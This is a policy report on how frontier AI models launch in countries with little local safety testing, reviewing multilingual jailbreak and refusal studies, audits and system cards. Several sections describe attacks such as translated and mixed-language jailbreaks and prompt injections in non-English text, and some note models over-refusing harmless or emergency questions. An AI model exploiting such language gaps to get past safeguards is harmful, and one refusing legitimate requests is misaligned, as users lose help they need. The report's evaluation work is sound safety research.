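# Safety testing duties when frontier AI models launch in countries they were barely tested for

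## What counts as safety evidence for a particular country

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable available at the time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) includes any model whose performance is no more than a year behind the best. A small number of companies train such models and usually release each new one in many countries at once, but their safety testing is much narrower. Most multilingual safety benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) cover between 10 and 20 of the world's more than 7,000 languages, according to *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded.

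Safety testing duties are legal rules that require a company to test a model, or document its tests, when it offers the model to the public. They differ by jurisdiction, and many countries have none that cover general-purpose AI. For any one country, it is therefore an open question what, if anything, a company must show about that country before people there start using its model.

### How a model reaches a country

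A company trains one model and runs it in data centres that may be on a different continent from its users. It makes the model available in a new country by adding that country to a list. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Supported Countries* has 208 entries for the ChatGPT app, and OpenAI may block accounts that connect from anywhere else. OpenAI keeps a separate list of 188 for its programming interface (API), which other firms' software uses to send requests to the model and receive answers. The 20 places missing from the API list are all territories, such as Bermuda and Greenland, rather than sovereign states.

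Companies can add many countries to these lists at once. In 2023 Anthropic opened its Claude.ai chatbot to 95 countries in a single announcement, as VentureBeat's *Anthropic brings Claude AI to more countries but still no Canada* reported. That probably doesn't reflect 95 separate safety judgements. When companies explain why a place is off the list, the reasons are mostly legal or political. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) cites "legal, regulatory, and security risks", not how well the model works in the local language. Country and language coverage also don't expand together. Google lists over 170 countries and territories for a set of experimental AI features in its office software, but only eight languages for the Gmail feature that drafts emails.

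Next, local firms such as banks, clinics and start-ups connect to the API or rent the model through a cloud service, write their own instructions for it, and sell the result under their own names. Many people in the country will use the model through these products, and some will never learn whose model it is.

None of these steps requires a test in the country concerned. The provider needs evidence about the country only if a law there, or a customer with enough bargaining power, requires it. *Closing the AI Assurance Divide* (Dias, 2026), a policy brief for the non-profit Partnership on AI, finds that most developing countries have yet to adopt AI-specific rules of that kind. Several developers promised multilingual evaluations in the New Delhi commitments of February 2026, but *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) notes that these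 commitments are nonbinding. General laws on personal data or consumer protection still apply to the service, but few require a safety test of the model.

### The model, the product and the companies behind them

A model's provider is the company that develops it and makes it available. A deployer is an organisation, like the bank or the clinic above, that uses the model in a product or service. Both terms come from EU law, which also uses "downstream provider" for a firm that builds a model into its own system (the European Commission's *Article 3* page gives the full definitions).

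Placing on the market means first making a model or system available in a jurisdiction, and most pre-launch duties apply at that point. It doesn't require a sale or a local office. The European Commission's *General FAQ* counts APIs, downloads, cloud services and integration into applications, whether or not the company is in the EU. The law firm Freshfields, drawing on the Commission's list of examples, adds web chatbots and app-store apps. A provider therefore places its model on the market the day it opens the API, perhaps months before anyone has designed the clinic's chatbot. Any evidence available that day is about the model, not the product that could later harm people.

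Under Recital 97 of the EU AI Act, a model becomes a system only when someone adds components such as a user interface. In practice, the additions include the system prompt (standing instructions that the deployer writes and the user does not see), filters on inputs and outputs, and sometimes fine-tuning (further training on narrower material). Tests of the bare model are still the most common kind, according to Dias, and they miss risks that these additions introduce. Testing an app can also mislead, because the app may have passed because of a good filter, which a local firm using the same model through the API may not have.

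The Frontier Model Forum wants the model and the product tested separately to help locate faults. If a safeguard (any measure that stops a model giving harmful help) fails in some language, the fault may lie in the model's training or in a filter around the model, and each needs a different fix.

### Testing, auditing and assurance

People use these words loosely, and a provider can benefit from the looseness.

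An evaluation is a measurement. Sending a model 500 harmful requests in Swahili and counting the refusals is an evaluation, whether a researcher or the provider itself does it. Brundage and colleagues use a separate term, verification, for checking a specific claim, such as a provider's statement that it tested in 40 languages. An audit can include both, but it requires a party independent of the provider to examine the records and systems against stated criteria and report a judgement.

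Assurance is evidence and argument, open to checking by someone else, that a model is acceptably safe for a stated use. The stated use matters a great deal, because five hundred refusals in Swahili don't show whether a Swahili symptom checker will tell the parent of a feverish child to go to hospital. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* uses a broader definition, which covers ways to "measure, evaluate and communicate" trustworthiness and includes assurance carried out by the developers themselves. The narrower definition is more useful to a regulator, who can check very little when a company assesses itself and publishes only the conclusion.

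Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of audit depth. An auditor at the lowest level relies heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about the properties of one system. An auditor at the highest level could rule out significant deception by the company. They place the best current practice at the lowest level and consider the top two not yet feasible.

A correct audit conclusion may also become misleading within days or weeks, as providers adjust the model and the software around it and users find new things to do with it. The audits that Brundage and colleagues describe also examine the developer, and leave particular high-risk settings to further checks on the deployed product. In their view, an audit of a company that builds on a frontier model is fully credible only if someone has audited the underlying model. A small country can probably get access to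 the local chatbot but probably can't see inside the model, so its own audit would give a partial answer.

A partial answer may still be useful, but few deployers pay for even that. Partnership on AI's *Can assurance help build AI systems that we can trust* (2026) describes demand for independent assurance as low and reports that clients request monitoring after launch less than any other service.

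### Five questions inside "tested for this market"

Market-specific evaluation is safety testing that covers the languages, laws, institutions, threats and product versions of the country where people will use the model. A provider could truthfully claim to have tested for a market after covering just one of these, so it helps to consider each one separately.

Safety evidence for a country should start with whether the model understands people there as they actually write, and whether its safeguards hold when they write that way. Actual writing includes dialect, two languages in one sentence, and words spelled in a borrowed alphabet, which the Frontier Model Forum lists among the ways to get a request past a filter. *The Scariest AI Interpreting and Translation True Stories* (rpstranslations, 2026), from an interpreter's blog, recounts the arrest of a man whose innocent greeting was machine-translated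 as a threat. That was a translation error rather than dangerous advice from a chatbot, but a chatbot that misreads its user can go wrong in the same way.

A model can be fluent in a country's language without knowing local facts and institutions, such as which diseases are common, what a clinic can treat and whom to call in an emergency. Bhatia and colleagues give the example of a health test translated from English into an Indian language. Tuberculosis is common in India and much rarer in parts of the West, so the translated test may contain no questions about its symptoms or care. A model could then pass without being tested on questions that many Indian users will ask. Bhatia and colleagues also say that a reproductive health service in the Philippines would need test questions that cover reproductive health and local barriers to care, as well as questions in Tagalog.

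Safety evidence also depends on what the country treats as harmful, especially in its law. India's constitution prohibits discrimination by caste, but a widely used bias test, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, covers nine categories that include race, religion and gender but not caste. A model could show no bias on the original test and still treat people differently by caste. Dias reports that evaluators in India had to adapt the test heavily or build new ones. Weak laws matter just as much. The Frontier Model Forum notes that where a country has few controls on access to biological materials, an answer that looks low-risk elsewhere may give an attacker real help.

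Local threats concern who would misuse the model and for what. According to Dias, criminal groups' use of AI for fraud is among the most prevalent AI risks in Southeast Asia. A provider that tests mainly for misuse in weapons and hacking could find that its model refuses every dangerous request in those tests but still writes a convincing message posing as a Thai bank and asking for a password. In the same brief, Dias warns that toxic speech tests designed around Western usage can miss coded hate speech used elsewhere.

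Safety evidence for a country also depends on which version of a model people there use, and providers often leave this vague. Companies sell models in several sizes, and the free app or the cheapest API option may run a smaller model than the one that gets the most publicity. At one point Google offered its Gemini web app in over 230 countries and territories and more than 40 languages, running Gemini 1.5 Flash, a model designed for speed and efficiency. Tests of a larger Gemini model would not have described the one those users had. The choice of models on cloud services also differs by region, and AWS's *Regional availability by models* lists the differences for Amazon's service. A firm that must keep its data in one region can use only the models offered there, which may include some near the end of their supported life.

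A good answer to one of these questions is weak evidence on the others. Version is a special case because results on language, facts, law and threats hold only for the version tested. It is also the easiest of the five questions to answer, since the provider already knows the answer and could state it in a sentence.

### An example country

A hypothetical country of 20 million people illustrates the problem. Its one main language is low-resource, meaning little digital text exists in it for training or testing, however many people speak it. People in the cities mix it with English. The data protection authority, which enforces personal data law, has a staff of 40 and oversees hospitals, banks and phone companies as well as AI. The country has no AI law and no AI safety institute, a government body that tests advanced models elsewhere.

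Suppose a provider adds a country to the list of places it serves, and its free app opens there with a smaller model. Four months later, a phone company launches a health-advice line in the country's main language, using the cheapest model in the provider's API. This breaks no rules, and no one was required to test anything. If a journalist asks the authority whether the health line is safe, its staff can read the provider's launch document, which covers the whole world, and ask how the phone company handles callers' data. But they can't tell whether the line works for callers who switch into English mid-sentence, whether it gives correct information about which clinics stock which drugs, or whether fraudsters are using the same model.

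### What each kind of evidence can show

Several kinds of evidence bear on that country, though none was produced with it in mind. Controlled tests come closest to measuring harm. Researchers give the same model the same request in different languages or settings and compare the answers, which can show whether a safeguard still works. But a result from Telugu or Swahili applies to the example country's language only by analogy, and the model may have changed since the test. Launch documents show what a provider chose to test and publish. A language they omit may still have been tested, but the documents give outsiders no evidence about it to rely on.

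Legal texts establish what a regulator could demand before launch. Enforcement cases are a check on them because they show what authorities have obtained from companies with no office in the country. Staffing and budget figures help show whether a staff of 40 could use a power if parliament granted it. Joint testing exercises, in which several governments' institutes share the work, give some idea of what a national test would cost and which parts a small team could do.

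The experience of medicines agencies is the most indirect evidence. Many smaller agencies practise reliance, which means they use another regulator's assessment in reaching their own decision and stay responsible for that decision. Their record can show how a small authority uses outside expertise and still makes its own judgement. But the comparison is limited because a provider can change a model soon after a review, whereas a tablet has the same contents in every country that approves it.

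## Controlled tests of whether safety carries over between languages and countries

In most controlled tests, researchers write a set of prompts, usually requests a model should refuse, and translate them into several languages. They send every version to the same model, grade the answers and compare the share of unsafe answers in each language. Since the model and the requests stay the same, any difference should come from the language. Government safety institutes have jointly tried this in ten languages, and university and company researchers have published many tests of their own.

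The results differ a lot. In one test, a Google model refused about 90% of harmful requests in English but only about 35% in Igala, a Nigerian language. In another, most of the leading models gave about as many unsafe answers in Swahili, Bengali and Javanese as in English and other widely used languages. Both results could be right, because the tests covered different models and languages. But the tests also have faults, some large enough to produce a gap where none exists.

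### Where the measurements can go wrong

Translation is the most obvious weak point in these tests. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) re-examined MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful prompts in ten languages that Yue Deng and colleagues published in 2023. Native speakers checked the 945 translations into Chinese, Thai and Bengali. They rated 40 as poor or unintelligible and found noticeable problems in another 66. In Bengali, a question about stealing a car had become a question about warming one up. If a model answers the Bengali question, the test may record a safety failure even though the answer is harmless.

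Grading is harder to check. Most large tests use a language model, called an LLM judge, to grade answers in place of a human, and the judge may be weakest in the languages where the test matters most. Researchers usually have people grade a sample too and report Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. *ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 judge models with human graders and found that 13 agreed less with the humans on translated Korean prompts than on the English originals. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) warns that answers in a language the model handles poorly may be so garbled that the grade reflects bad grammar rather than bad safety.

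Even a well-translated prompt can be a poor fit for the country where the language is spoken. Zhang and colleagues asked native speakers about 30 well-translated prompts on which models did much worse than expected in the speakers' language. The speakers found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12 of them, such as a reference to US Social Security numbers. In some cases the translation sounded less threatening than the English. The sample is small, and the researchers consider cultural mismatch a plausible but unproven cause of odd results.

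### Evidence that safeguards weaken

The smallest test found the largest drop in refusals. In January 2026, Faruna (2026), in *LSR*, sent Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash 14 harmful requests per language in English and four West African languages. The model refused about 90% of them in English, 55% in Yoruba, 50% in Igbo, 40% in Hausa and 35% in Igala. Igala has roughly 2 million speakers and very little digital text, while Yoruba, Igbo and Hausa each have tens of millions of speakers.

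Faruna defines a score for the loss as 1 minus the ratio of the refusal rate in the language to the refusal rate in English. The published scores, from 0.35 for Yoruba to 0.55 for Igala, are instead plain differences between the two rates (0.90 minus 0.55 for Yoruba, for example). The formula gives 0.39 for Yoruba and 0.61 for Igala, so the published scores slightly understate the loss.

Two other problems matter more. First, the English prompts are blunt requests, whereas the West African ones put the same harmful request in a local cultural setting. Faruna did this deliberately, to test whether the model responds to the intent or the wording, and argues that language is still the main factor. But such settings also made the model more compliant in English, so the comparison mixes the effect of language with the effect of setting. Second, the grader detects refusals by matching a list of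 English phrases and by counting very short answers as refusals. It would record a longer refusal in Yoruba as compliance, which would produce the kind of gap that Faruna reports.

With 14 prompts, each one moves the rate by seven percentage points, and the difference between Yoruba and Igala is about three prompts, so the frequency of failures is very uncertain. Still, Faruna documents four cases, one per language, in which the model gave harmful content that it hadn't given in answer to the English prompts.

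For *IndicSafe*, Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026) wrote 500 prompts about subjects such as caste, religion, health and politics in South Asia, including 125 harmless ones as a control. Native speakers translated them into 12 languages, including Hindi, Bengali, Odia and Nepali. Ten models produced 60,000 answers, and OpenAI's GPT-4o labelled each one safe, unsafe, refusal or ambiguous.

Its best-known figure is 12.8% agreement across languages. The measure is very strict. It counts a prompt as consistent only if every translated version got the same one of the four labels, so agreement can be low even when a model's safety is far from random. If a model gave its usual label 84% of the time in each language, independently, all 12 versions would match for only about 12% of prompts. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri also publish a consistency score for each model, ranging from 58% for a small Mistral model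 to 85% for xAI's Grok-3.

Some of the disagreement may also have nothing to do with safety. The judge's instructions define a safe answer as one that is harmless "or contains an appropriate refusal", so the same polite refusal could get either of two labels. The test also cut answers off at 200 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Models often need more tokens for the same sentence in Indian scripts than in English, so some answers would have stopped before they were finished. In one of the paper's examples, the judge marked a Kannada answer ambiguous because it was incomplete. GPT-4o's agreement with human graders was moderate, with a kappa of 0.64 overall and 0.57 in Nepali.

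The differences between models are harder to explain away. The judge marked 1% of Grok-3's answers as unsafe, 3% of Claude Sonnet 4's and 5% of Llama 4's, compared with 21% for GPT-4o mini, 46% for Mistral 7B and 50% for Qwen 1.5 7B. The weaker models also refused many harmless questions, including 62% of those put to Mistral 7B in Punjabi.

Mixed-language text may be a bigger problem than any single language. *Bridging the Multilingual Safety Divide* (Banerjee, Hazra and Mukherjee, 2026) summarises an experiment by the same group in which harmful requests succeeded about 9% of the time in English and about 69% of the time when the text mixed languages. The rate passed 90% in some Arabic and Hindi cases. The weakness also appeared in text that ordinary users had written. In the example country, a test in the main language alone would miss much of what city dwellers type.

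### Correct answers in Hausa

Refusal tests can't detect bad advice in answers to legitimate questions. For *Safety That Does Not Transfer*, Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026) wrote 12 medical questions in English and Hausa about malaria, sickle cell disease and tuberculosis. Some described an emergency, and others prompted the model to approve a dangerous step, such as stopping tuberculosis treatment early. Two fluent Hausa speakers graded 128 answers against Nigeria's national treatment guidelines without seeing each other's grades. A correct answer scored 2, a partially correct one 1, a wrong or unintelligible one 0 and a harmful one −1.

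Five of the six models were small enough to run on ordinary computers without an internet connection. Their average score fell from 1.57 in English to −0.03 in Hausa. The sixth, a frontier model that the team reached through Google's API, fell from 2.00 to 1.75. The graders initially marked as harmful 5% of the small models' English answers and 38% of their Hausa answers.

The small models failed in different ways. Google's MedGemma 4B, a medical model, mostly produced nothing in Hausa before the time limit. Llama 3.1 8B answered many of the Hausa questions in Swahili, an unrelated language from the other side of the continent. Qwen 2.5 7B gave harmful answers more often. These failures carry different risks, because a person is unlikely to act on a missing answer but may well act on wrong advice that sounds fluent and confident. The two medical models did no better in Hausa than general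 models of similar size, and often did worse.

Gabriel and colleagues conclude that Hausa isn't the obstacle, because a frontier model coped with it. But only eight of the study's 128 answers came from that model, since five small models answering 24 questions each account for the other 120. API errors had removed the rest of the frontier model's answers. The published averages for each disease fit this split only if all eight answers were about tuberculosis, four in each language. On tuberculosis alone, the small models' Hausa average works out at 0.05, still far below the frontier model's 1.75, but the study doesn't show how the frontier model handles malaria or sickle cell disease in Hausa.

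The harm figures are even less reliable. The two graders often disagreed on which answers were harmful (kappa 0.22), mainly because they differed on whether an unintelligible reply to an emergency counts as harm. After the team settled on a rule, the 38% figure fell to 25%. Neither grader had clinical training. They agreed much more on the correctness scores (kappa 0.70), which are the basis for the main result, and the second grader also scored the frontier model far higher.

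### Evidence that the gap has mostly closed

Lee and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI and South Korea's AI Safety Institute, repeated the MultiJail test on 13 models. They collected 81,900 responses, two from each model to every prompt, and compared three low-resource languages (Bengali, Swahili and Javanese) with four high-resource ones (English, Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese). The original MultiJail study had found models much less safe in the low-resource group. This time, 24.5% of answers were unsafe in the low-resource languages and 22.2% in the high-resource ones.

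| Model | Gap in unsafe answers, low-resource minus high-resource (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +17.4 |
| EXAONE 3.5 7.8B | +9.4 |
| Mistral Large 3 | +8.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +2.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | +0.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +0.04 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −0.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | −0.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −0.3 |
| o4-mini | −0.5 |
| Llama 4 | −1.1 |
| Kimi K2 | −1.5 |
| Qwen 3 | −1.5 |

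The paper's summary is more favourable than these figures. It puts all frontier models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google within one point of zero, but Gemini 3 Pro is at +2.8. It also describes the 13 models as releases from 2025 and 2026, but Gemma 2, EXAONE 3.5 and Llama 3.1 came out in 2024. Excluding those three strengthens the case that the gap is closing, because the other ten average about 0.6 points, or slightly below zero without Mistral Large 3.

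The sizes of the gaps are more informative than the paper's significance tests. The paper reports that the overall gap could easily be chance (p = 0.24). But if each answer counted as an independent observation, a gap of 2.3 points over that many answers would be far larger than chance would produce, so the test must have used a much coarser unit of analysis. The significance marks on individual models are also odd, because Qwen 3's gap of −1.5 is marked significant and Llama 3.1's gap of +17.4 isn't.

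A second large study of the same prompts had similar results. Zhang and colleagues ran MultiJail ten times on each of 61 model configurations and collected 1.9 million answers. In 22 of the 61, the model was least safe in English. Many configurations are the same model at different settings, so this count is weaker evidence than it seems. With one setting per model, it is 6 of 16. The pattern depends heavily on the company. Every Grok and DeepSeek configuration was least safe in English, while OpenAI's models were often least safe in Swahili or Javanese. Grok gave unsafe answers 22% of the time in English and 12% in Bengali. Zhang and colleagues checked whether Grok had merely failed to understand the prompts in low-resource languages and found signs of that in only about 2% of answers.

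The sample is particularly relevant to smaller markets because most of the 16 models are the cheaper versions that companies sell alongside their flagships, such as GPT-4.1 nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5. The phone company in the example country would probably choose one of these cheaper models.

A small gap between languages doesn't show that a model is safe, because a model that gives unsafe answers to a fifth of the prompts in every language has no gap at all. MultiJail has also been public since 2023, so developers have had years to train against its prompts or similar ones. Good results on it may therefore be weaker evidence of how a model handles unpublished requests.

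### Separating the language from the country

Translating a prompt changes its language but not its setting, so a Korean translation of a request about an American agency still concerns an American agency. The main experiment in *ROK-FORTRESS* was designed to separate the effects of language and setting. Lee and colleagues took 670 harmful requests tied to a particular place and prepared each in four versions: English with American details, English with Korean details, Korean with American details, and Korean with Korean details. Another 565 requests had no local content and needed only an English and a Korean version. The requests covered subjects such as weapons, terrorism, organised crime and leaks of military information.

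Three judge models checked each answer against a list of up to seven yes-or-no questions about harmful content. Each question had a weight of 1, 2 or 3 for severity. An answer's score is the weighted share of "yes" verdicts, or zero if the model refused. A model's score is the average over all requests, on a scale from 0 to 100. The effect of language is the English score minus the Korean score on the requests without local content. The effect of setting is the American-setting score minus the Korean-setting score, averaged over the two languages.

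Lee and colleagues found that scores across 14 models were about 10 points lower in Korean than in English, and about 4 points lower with Korean details than with American ones. They had expected the opposite, because they thought local details would get past safeguards built around American examples. The language effect held for every model except Qwen 3 and Gemini 3 Pro.

Some of this apparent safety comes from the way the prompts were made. Red-teamers (people who attack a model to find its weaknesses) had repeatedly refined them against American models, and prompts tuned to one language may work less well in another. To check, the team reduced every request to a plain sentence or two. The average language effect then fell from 10 percentage points to about 1. The five closed models, available only through the company's own service, still complied less often in Korean, by 4.5 points on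 average, while the five international open models, which anyone can download, complied more often in Korean, by 6 points. The older finding that safeguards weaken outside English therefore still held for those open models when the request was simple.

The models also refused harmless requests more often in Korean, with some refusing roughly twice as often. More frequent refusals don't account for the whole effect, because 12 of the 14 models also gave less harmful content in Korean when they did answer.

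The result on local setting may not hold for other kinds of harm. Lee and colleagues discuss two other Korean benchmarks, CAGE and KSAFE-MM, in which prompts adapted to Korea got past safeguards more often than generic ones. KSAFE-MM used images and new questions about sensitive Korean history and society, whereas *ROK-FORTRESS* mostly replaced American names and places with Korean equivalents. A model that recognises a bomb threat in any setting may still miss a harm that exists only in one country.

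### Why the studies disagree

Differences between models explain much of the variation in results. The worst results in *IndicSafe* and the Hausa study come from models with 4 to 9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), as do the two largest gaps in the MultiJail replication. Most of these small models also date from 2023 or 2024, so the studies can't separate the effects of size and age. Neither size nor age fully explains the gaps. Mistral Large 3 is recent and very large but has a gap of 8.8 points, while Gemma 2 9B is small and old but has a gap of less than one point. A company's effort on safety in other languages probably matters too, but none of these tests measures it.

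"Low-resource" also covers languages of very different sizes. Bengali, Swahili and Javanese have far more speakers and online text than Igala. The reassuring results are very weak evidence about languages of Igala's size, and the only alarming result for Igala comes from 14 prompts scored by a poor grader.

Whether a model looks safer or less safe outside English can depend on the kind of prompt. Mistral Large 3 scored 28 points lower in Korean than in English on the elaborate *ROK-FORTRESS* prompts, which made it look much safer outside English. On MultiJail's simpler prompts, it was clearly less safe in low-resource languages. A tester who ran only one of these tests would have reached a conclusion that the other contradicts.

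The tests also differ in what they count as a failure. Gemma 2 9B treated high- and low-resource languages almost equally in the replication, but its average medical score fell from 1.83 in English to 0.67 in Hausa. Gabriel and colleagues found that its typical response in Hausa was to refuse. That looks like good behaviour in a refusal test, but it fails a parent whose child can no longer drink. The Hausa study counted refusals as harmful when the question described an emergency. *LSR* might have recorded the same Hausa refusal as compliance, because it contained no English refusal phrase.

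On balance, the evidence offers fairly narrow reassurance. Recent models from most leading companies refuse plainly harmful requests about as reliably in Bengali or Swahili as in English. There is less evidence on smaller languages, mixed-language text, small open models and practical advice, but most of it is unfavourable. The phone company's health line in the example country involves at least three of those four. The newest models in these comparisons date from around the start of 2026, and providers have since released newer ones, so even the favourable results don't cover the latest models.

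### Why safeguards weaken in some languages

The usual explanation is that companies do most of their safety training in English and it carries over imperfectly. This is probably right as far as it goes, but it doesn't explain why a model refuses one request in Javanese and answers another. Zhang and colleagues tried to separate the possible causes with item response theory, a method that exam designers use to tell a hard question from a weak student. Their formula for the chance of a safe answer is:

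P(safe) = σ(α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

The function σ turns the result into a probability between 0 and 1. The first bracket describes the model, where θ is its general level of safety and δ is how much that level changes in the given language. The second bracket describes the difficulty, where β is how hard the prompt is to handle safely in English, γ is the extra difficulty of the language as a whole, and τ is the remaining difficulty specific to that prompt in that language. The multiplier α measures how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones.

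Judging by τ, 44% of the prompts were harder in Javanese than in English, even after allowing for the general effect of the language. The share was 34% in Swahili and between 17% and 27% in the other seven languages. The language and the category of harm together explained only about 8% of the variation in τ, so most of it came from differences between individual prompts. τ tended to be largest for prompts about physical crimes, such as theft and weapons offences, rather than abstract harms such as discrimination. The average refusal rate for a language can therefore look fine while a model fails badly on particular requests.

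Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ, so poor translation is probably not the main reason for the gap. It did produce some of the most extreme values, however. The team found six severe mistranslations among the 50 most extreme cases in the languages that native speakers had checked.

Models were also less predictable in low-resource languages. When Zhang and colleagues sent the same prompt ten times, the answers switched between safe and unsafe more often in Javanese, Bengali and Swahili than in English. A tester who sends each prompt only once could easily get an unrepresentative answer.

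The team fitted the formula to data from every language but one, then used it to predict the results for the language left out. Given one safe and one unsafe answer, the formula ranked them correctly about 87% of the time. Results from other languages can therefore help a small country work out which models and prompts are risky. But the ranking doesn't show how often models fail, so a tester would still have to measure that locally. All ten languages in the data also have many speakers.

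*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) looked for the cause in models' internal activity and found that it still distinguishes harmful from harmless requests in low-resource languages, though more weakly, even when the model answers the harmful ones. Artificially strengthening this signal in Qwen 2.5 7B restored refusals, though lower-resource languages needed more strengthening. If this holds for other models, a company would mainly have to make its model act on the harm it already detects, rather than teach it to recognize harm again in each language.

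It is unclear how far this extends. Wang and colleagues earlier reported that the internal pattern behind refusals is nearly the same in all 14 languages they tested. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) objects that only three of those languages, Polish, Thai and Yoruba, were mid- or low-resource. It also leaves open whether a strong misalignment seen in Yoruba is peculiar to that language or common to low-resource languages.

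Banerjee and colleagues report that in mixed-language text, the model's attention shifts away from the words that signal danger and towards harmless parts of the sentence. Correcting for this recovered about 80% of the lost safety. In separate work on single languages, their group adjusted about 3% of a model's parameters and improved safety in all ten languages tested without damaging its general ability. These results are encouraging because the fixes don't require a company to retrain the whole model. But the same group found that factual corrections made in English often didn't carry over to Hindi, Tamil and Kannada. A provider that fixes a fault after launch and checks the fix only in English may leave the fault in place in other languages.

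### What no test covers

A test can only find the failures its designers thought to include. Most of the tests above start from a list of things a model shouldn't say and check whether it says them in another language. Such a list doesn't cover a user who is in danger and mentions it indirectly. *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says* (Egal and Taskin, 2026) studies the case of a child being abused at home. Research on child protection shows that children often reveal abuse in passing, for example while asking for help with homework, and may then take it back.

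Egal and Taskin reviewed 174 categories of harm in 17 published safety taxonomies and benchmarks, including those of OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Meta, and several written especially for children. Of the 144 categories they could classify clearly, 104 concern what the model produces, 25 what the user intends, and 15 the user's own situation or the effect on the user. None of the 15 covers harm that another person is doing to the user. Child abuse appears many times, but as content to block or a request to refuse.

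In August 2026 they then tested six popular chatbots with five invented conversations. None of the 30 responses included the open, gentle follow-up question that specialists recommend when a child partially discloses something. All six chatbots recognised the harm when a child reported that a friend was being abused and asked how to keep it secret, but they mostly carried on with the task when the child mentioned their own situation in passing. The test was small and the two authors graded the answers themselves, but the gap in the taxonomies doesn't depend on these results.

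Translating the existing tests wouldn't help. Egal and Taskin found that recent Arabic safety benchmarks, some of which cover regional dialects carefully, also test only for text that a model shouldn't produce. Children who speak Arabic may use dialect, mix in English, write Arabic in Latin letters or approach a sensitive subject in ways that an English-speaking test writer wouldn't expect.

Writing the missing test is difficult even in one language. Children often complain about their parents, so a system that treated every complaint as abuse would report many innocent families. Existing safety filters can only block or refuse, which is the wrong response to a child asking for help. Alerting a parent could make things worse if that parent is the abuser. A good answer also depends on where the child lives, because it would need to name a local service that takes such calls and that a child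 can contact safely.

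## What developers report about languages and countries when they launch

When a provider releases a new model, few outsiders have tested it, and most of the safety evidence comes from the provider. The provider usually publishes this evidence in a system card, a document that describes the model's abilities, the tests the company ran and the safeguards it added. The phone company in the example country could read the card before choosing a model for its health line, and the data protection authority could read it after a complaint. Both would want to know which languages each safety test covered, how the model performed in each language, and whether the results apply to the version sold locally.

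The 2026 cards from OpenAI and Anthropic are long but organised by type of risk, so these questions are hard to answer. If a card doesn't mention a language, the company may still have tested it and included the result in an average. Companies that follow the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI also send the EU's AI Office a Model Report, which may include tests that the public card omits.

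### OpenAI's tests by type of harm

OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September, alongside what was then its most capable public model. The card's main test of harmful requests, the Production Benchmarks, uses conversations modelled on difficult examples from real use. OpenAI picked cases that its existing models handled badly, then measured how often the new model's answers stayed within company policy. Other tests cover users under 18, requests that combine text and images, tasks in which the model acts as an agent, and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's training to refuse).

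OpenAI's descriptions of these tests don't give the language of the prompts. The headings in the card's first nine sections don't mention languages, although the sections may still contain results by language. The Production Benchmarks probably include several languages, because they reflect real use and people use ChatGPT in most of the world, but a reader can't tell which languages or how the model did in each.

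This matters because an average can hide a complete failure in a language that makes up little of the test. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that an AI agent will read. OpenAI reports that Astra resisted an average of 99.79% of such attacks. If 0.2% of the attacks had been in Hausa and all of those had succeeded, the average could still have been 99.8%. The Frontier Model Forum lists injections in non-English text as a known attack pattern, because screening built around English can miss them.

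Test results can hide differences in national law in the same way. OpenAI holds Astra to stricter limits with users it knows or predicts to be under 18, including limits on helping them get age-restricted goods. But the minimum age for buying beer, for example, is 16 in Germany and 21 in the United States. OpenAI doesn't mention any country's rules in its account of the under-18 tests, so good scores don't show that the model knows the local ones. The company has built at least one test for a particular country, IndQA for India, which covers cultural understanding and reasoning in 12 languages and 10 areas of knowledge but doesn't measure whether a model's safeguards work.

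Cards can also change after launch. On 22 September, OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, because it had misconfigured the original runs. Anyone who read the card in the previous 19 days, perhaps to choose a model for a health line, would have seen the wrong figures. On the same day, OpenAI added an appendix on two other models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. A regulator that cites a card should therefore record when it read the card and which model the results are for.

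OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026) lists three categories of dangerous capability near the front: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Harm from these capabilities could cross any border, so it makes sense for the company to test for them centrally. Central testing works less well for bank fraud in the local language or wrong advice about a nearby clinic, because the tester needs to know the country.

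### Anthropic's scores by language

Anthropic publishes more about individual languages, but mostly about ability. Its *Multilingual support* page gives each model's score in a language as a percentage of the same model's English score. Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, scores 99.8% in Spanish, 99.4% in Hindi and 99.2% in both Bengali and Swahili. An earlier version of the page listed five older models, with scores from 78% to 91% in Swahili and from 53% to 80% in Yoruba. If both versions used the same test, the gap between English and Swahili for Anthropic's best model has shrunk from about nine percentage points to less than one.

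Its cheaper models still lose more accuracy outside English. Claude Haiku 5.5 gets 98.1% of its English score in Spanish but 95.4% in Bengali. If it answered 90% of the English questions correctly, its accuracy in Bengali would be about 86%, and its wrong answers would rise from 10 in every 100 to about 14.

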